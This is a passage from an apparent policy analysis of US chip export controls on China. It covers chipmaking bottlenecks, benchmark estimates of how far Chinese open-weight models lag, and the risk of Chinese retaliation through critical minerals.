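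The bottleneck is a stronger argument for the Match Act than for a ban on selling chips. If Chinese factories cannot meet existing demand, sending Huawei more customers will at first lengthen waiting lists and raise prices rather than increase output, and Huawei can spend the extra profit on research. Restricting chipmaking machines would directly limit how many chips those factories can produce, as long as the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate.

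American officials have misjudged China's chipmakers before. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that the 2022 controls were meant to keep Chinese production of advanced chips at 14 to 16 nanometers, but less than a year later Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. It also describes how AI developers could make up for weaker chips by using many more of them, which is inefficient but effective. This history is a reason to doubt forecasts that Huawei cannot catch up. Forecasts that controls must fail are also doubtful, since Huawei has been trying for four years and its best chip still trails a four-year-old Nvidia product.

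### What a three-month gap can show

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, China's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He based the estimate on scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

A three-month lag counts against any claim that the controls have given the United States a long lead in published models. Opponents of the controls can say that China nearly caught up despite them. Supporters can answer that Chinese companies did so partly with smuggled and rented American chips, which is a reason to close the gaps in the controls. Benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because they don't measure how far behind Kimi would be if the controls had never existed or had worked perfectly.

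The comparison between Chinese and American models is also one between open and closed models. By Raschka's estimate, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Some of the difference between models must therefore come from something other than access to chips, such as how much a company chooses to spend on a model it plans to give away. Benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers, but a chip shortage may first limit how many customers the model's maker can serve.

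We also can't yet judge the November rule by Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its developers did most of their work before the rule existed, and until at least February companies can still use computing power they rented earlier. Models trained entirely under the new restrictions will take longer to appear. A growing gap in late 2027 would be better evidence that the rule works, though American companies might also be pulling ahead for unrelated reasons.

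### The risk of Chinese retaliation

Beijing called the rule "economic coercion," but it could respond much more forcefully. Garcia Herrero points to China's dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals, which gives it leverage over foreign manufacturers, and notes that the US-China trade truce ends on January 10, 2027.

Fear of retaliation may already have weakened enforcement. On November 16 Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, the mere threat of Chinese countermeasures helped keep chips flowing to a suspected smuggler. It would also mean that stronger laws are not enough, because an official worried about rare earths could still put off blacklisting a company.

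If China restricts minerals in January, it will be hard to tell how much the chip controls contributed, because the two governments also disagree about tariffs and Taiwan, and Beijing could cite whichever grievance suited it. Manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI would bear most of the cost, which is one reason estimates of Nvidia's lost sales understate the total cost of the controls.

The truce expires nine days before the public comment period on the BIS rule closes, and about five weeks before existing data centers need their licenses. American negotiators could offer to soften the rule while it is still officially open to revision. They could not offer Blackwell chips during the AI Overwatch Act's 18-month ban without going back to Congress. The act's supporters regard that restriction as its purpose, but it would leave anyone hoping to trade chips for minerals, or for a deal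 on the pace of AI development, with less to offer.
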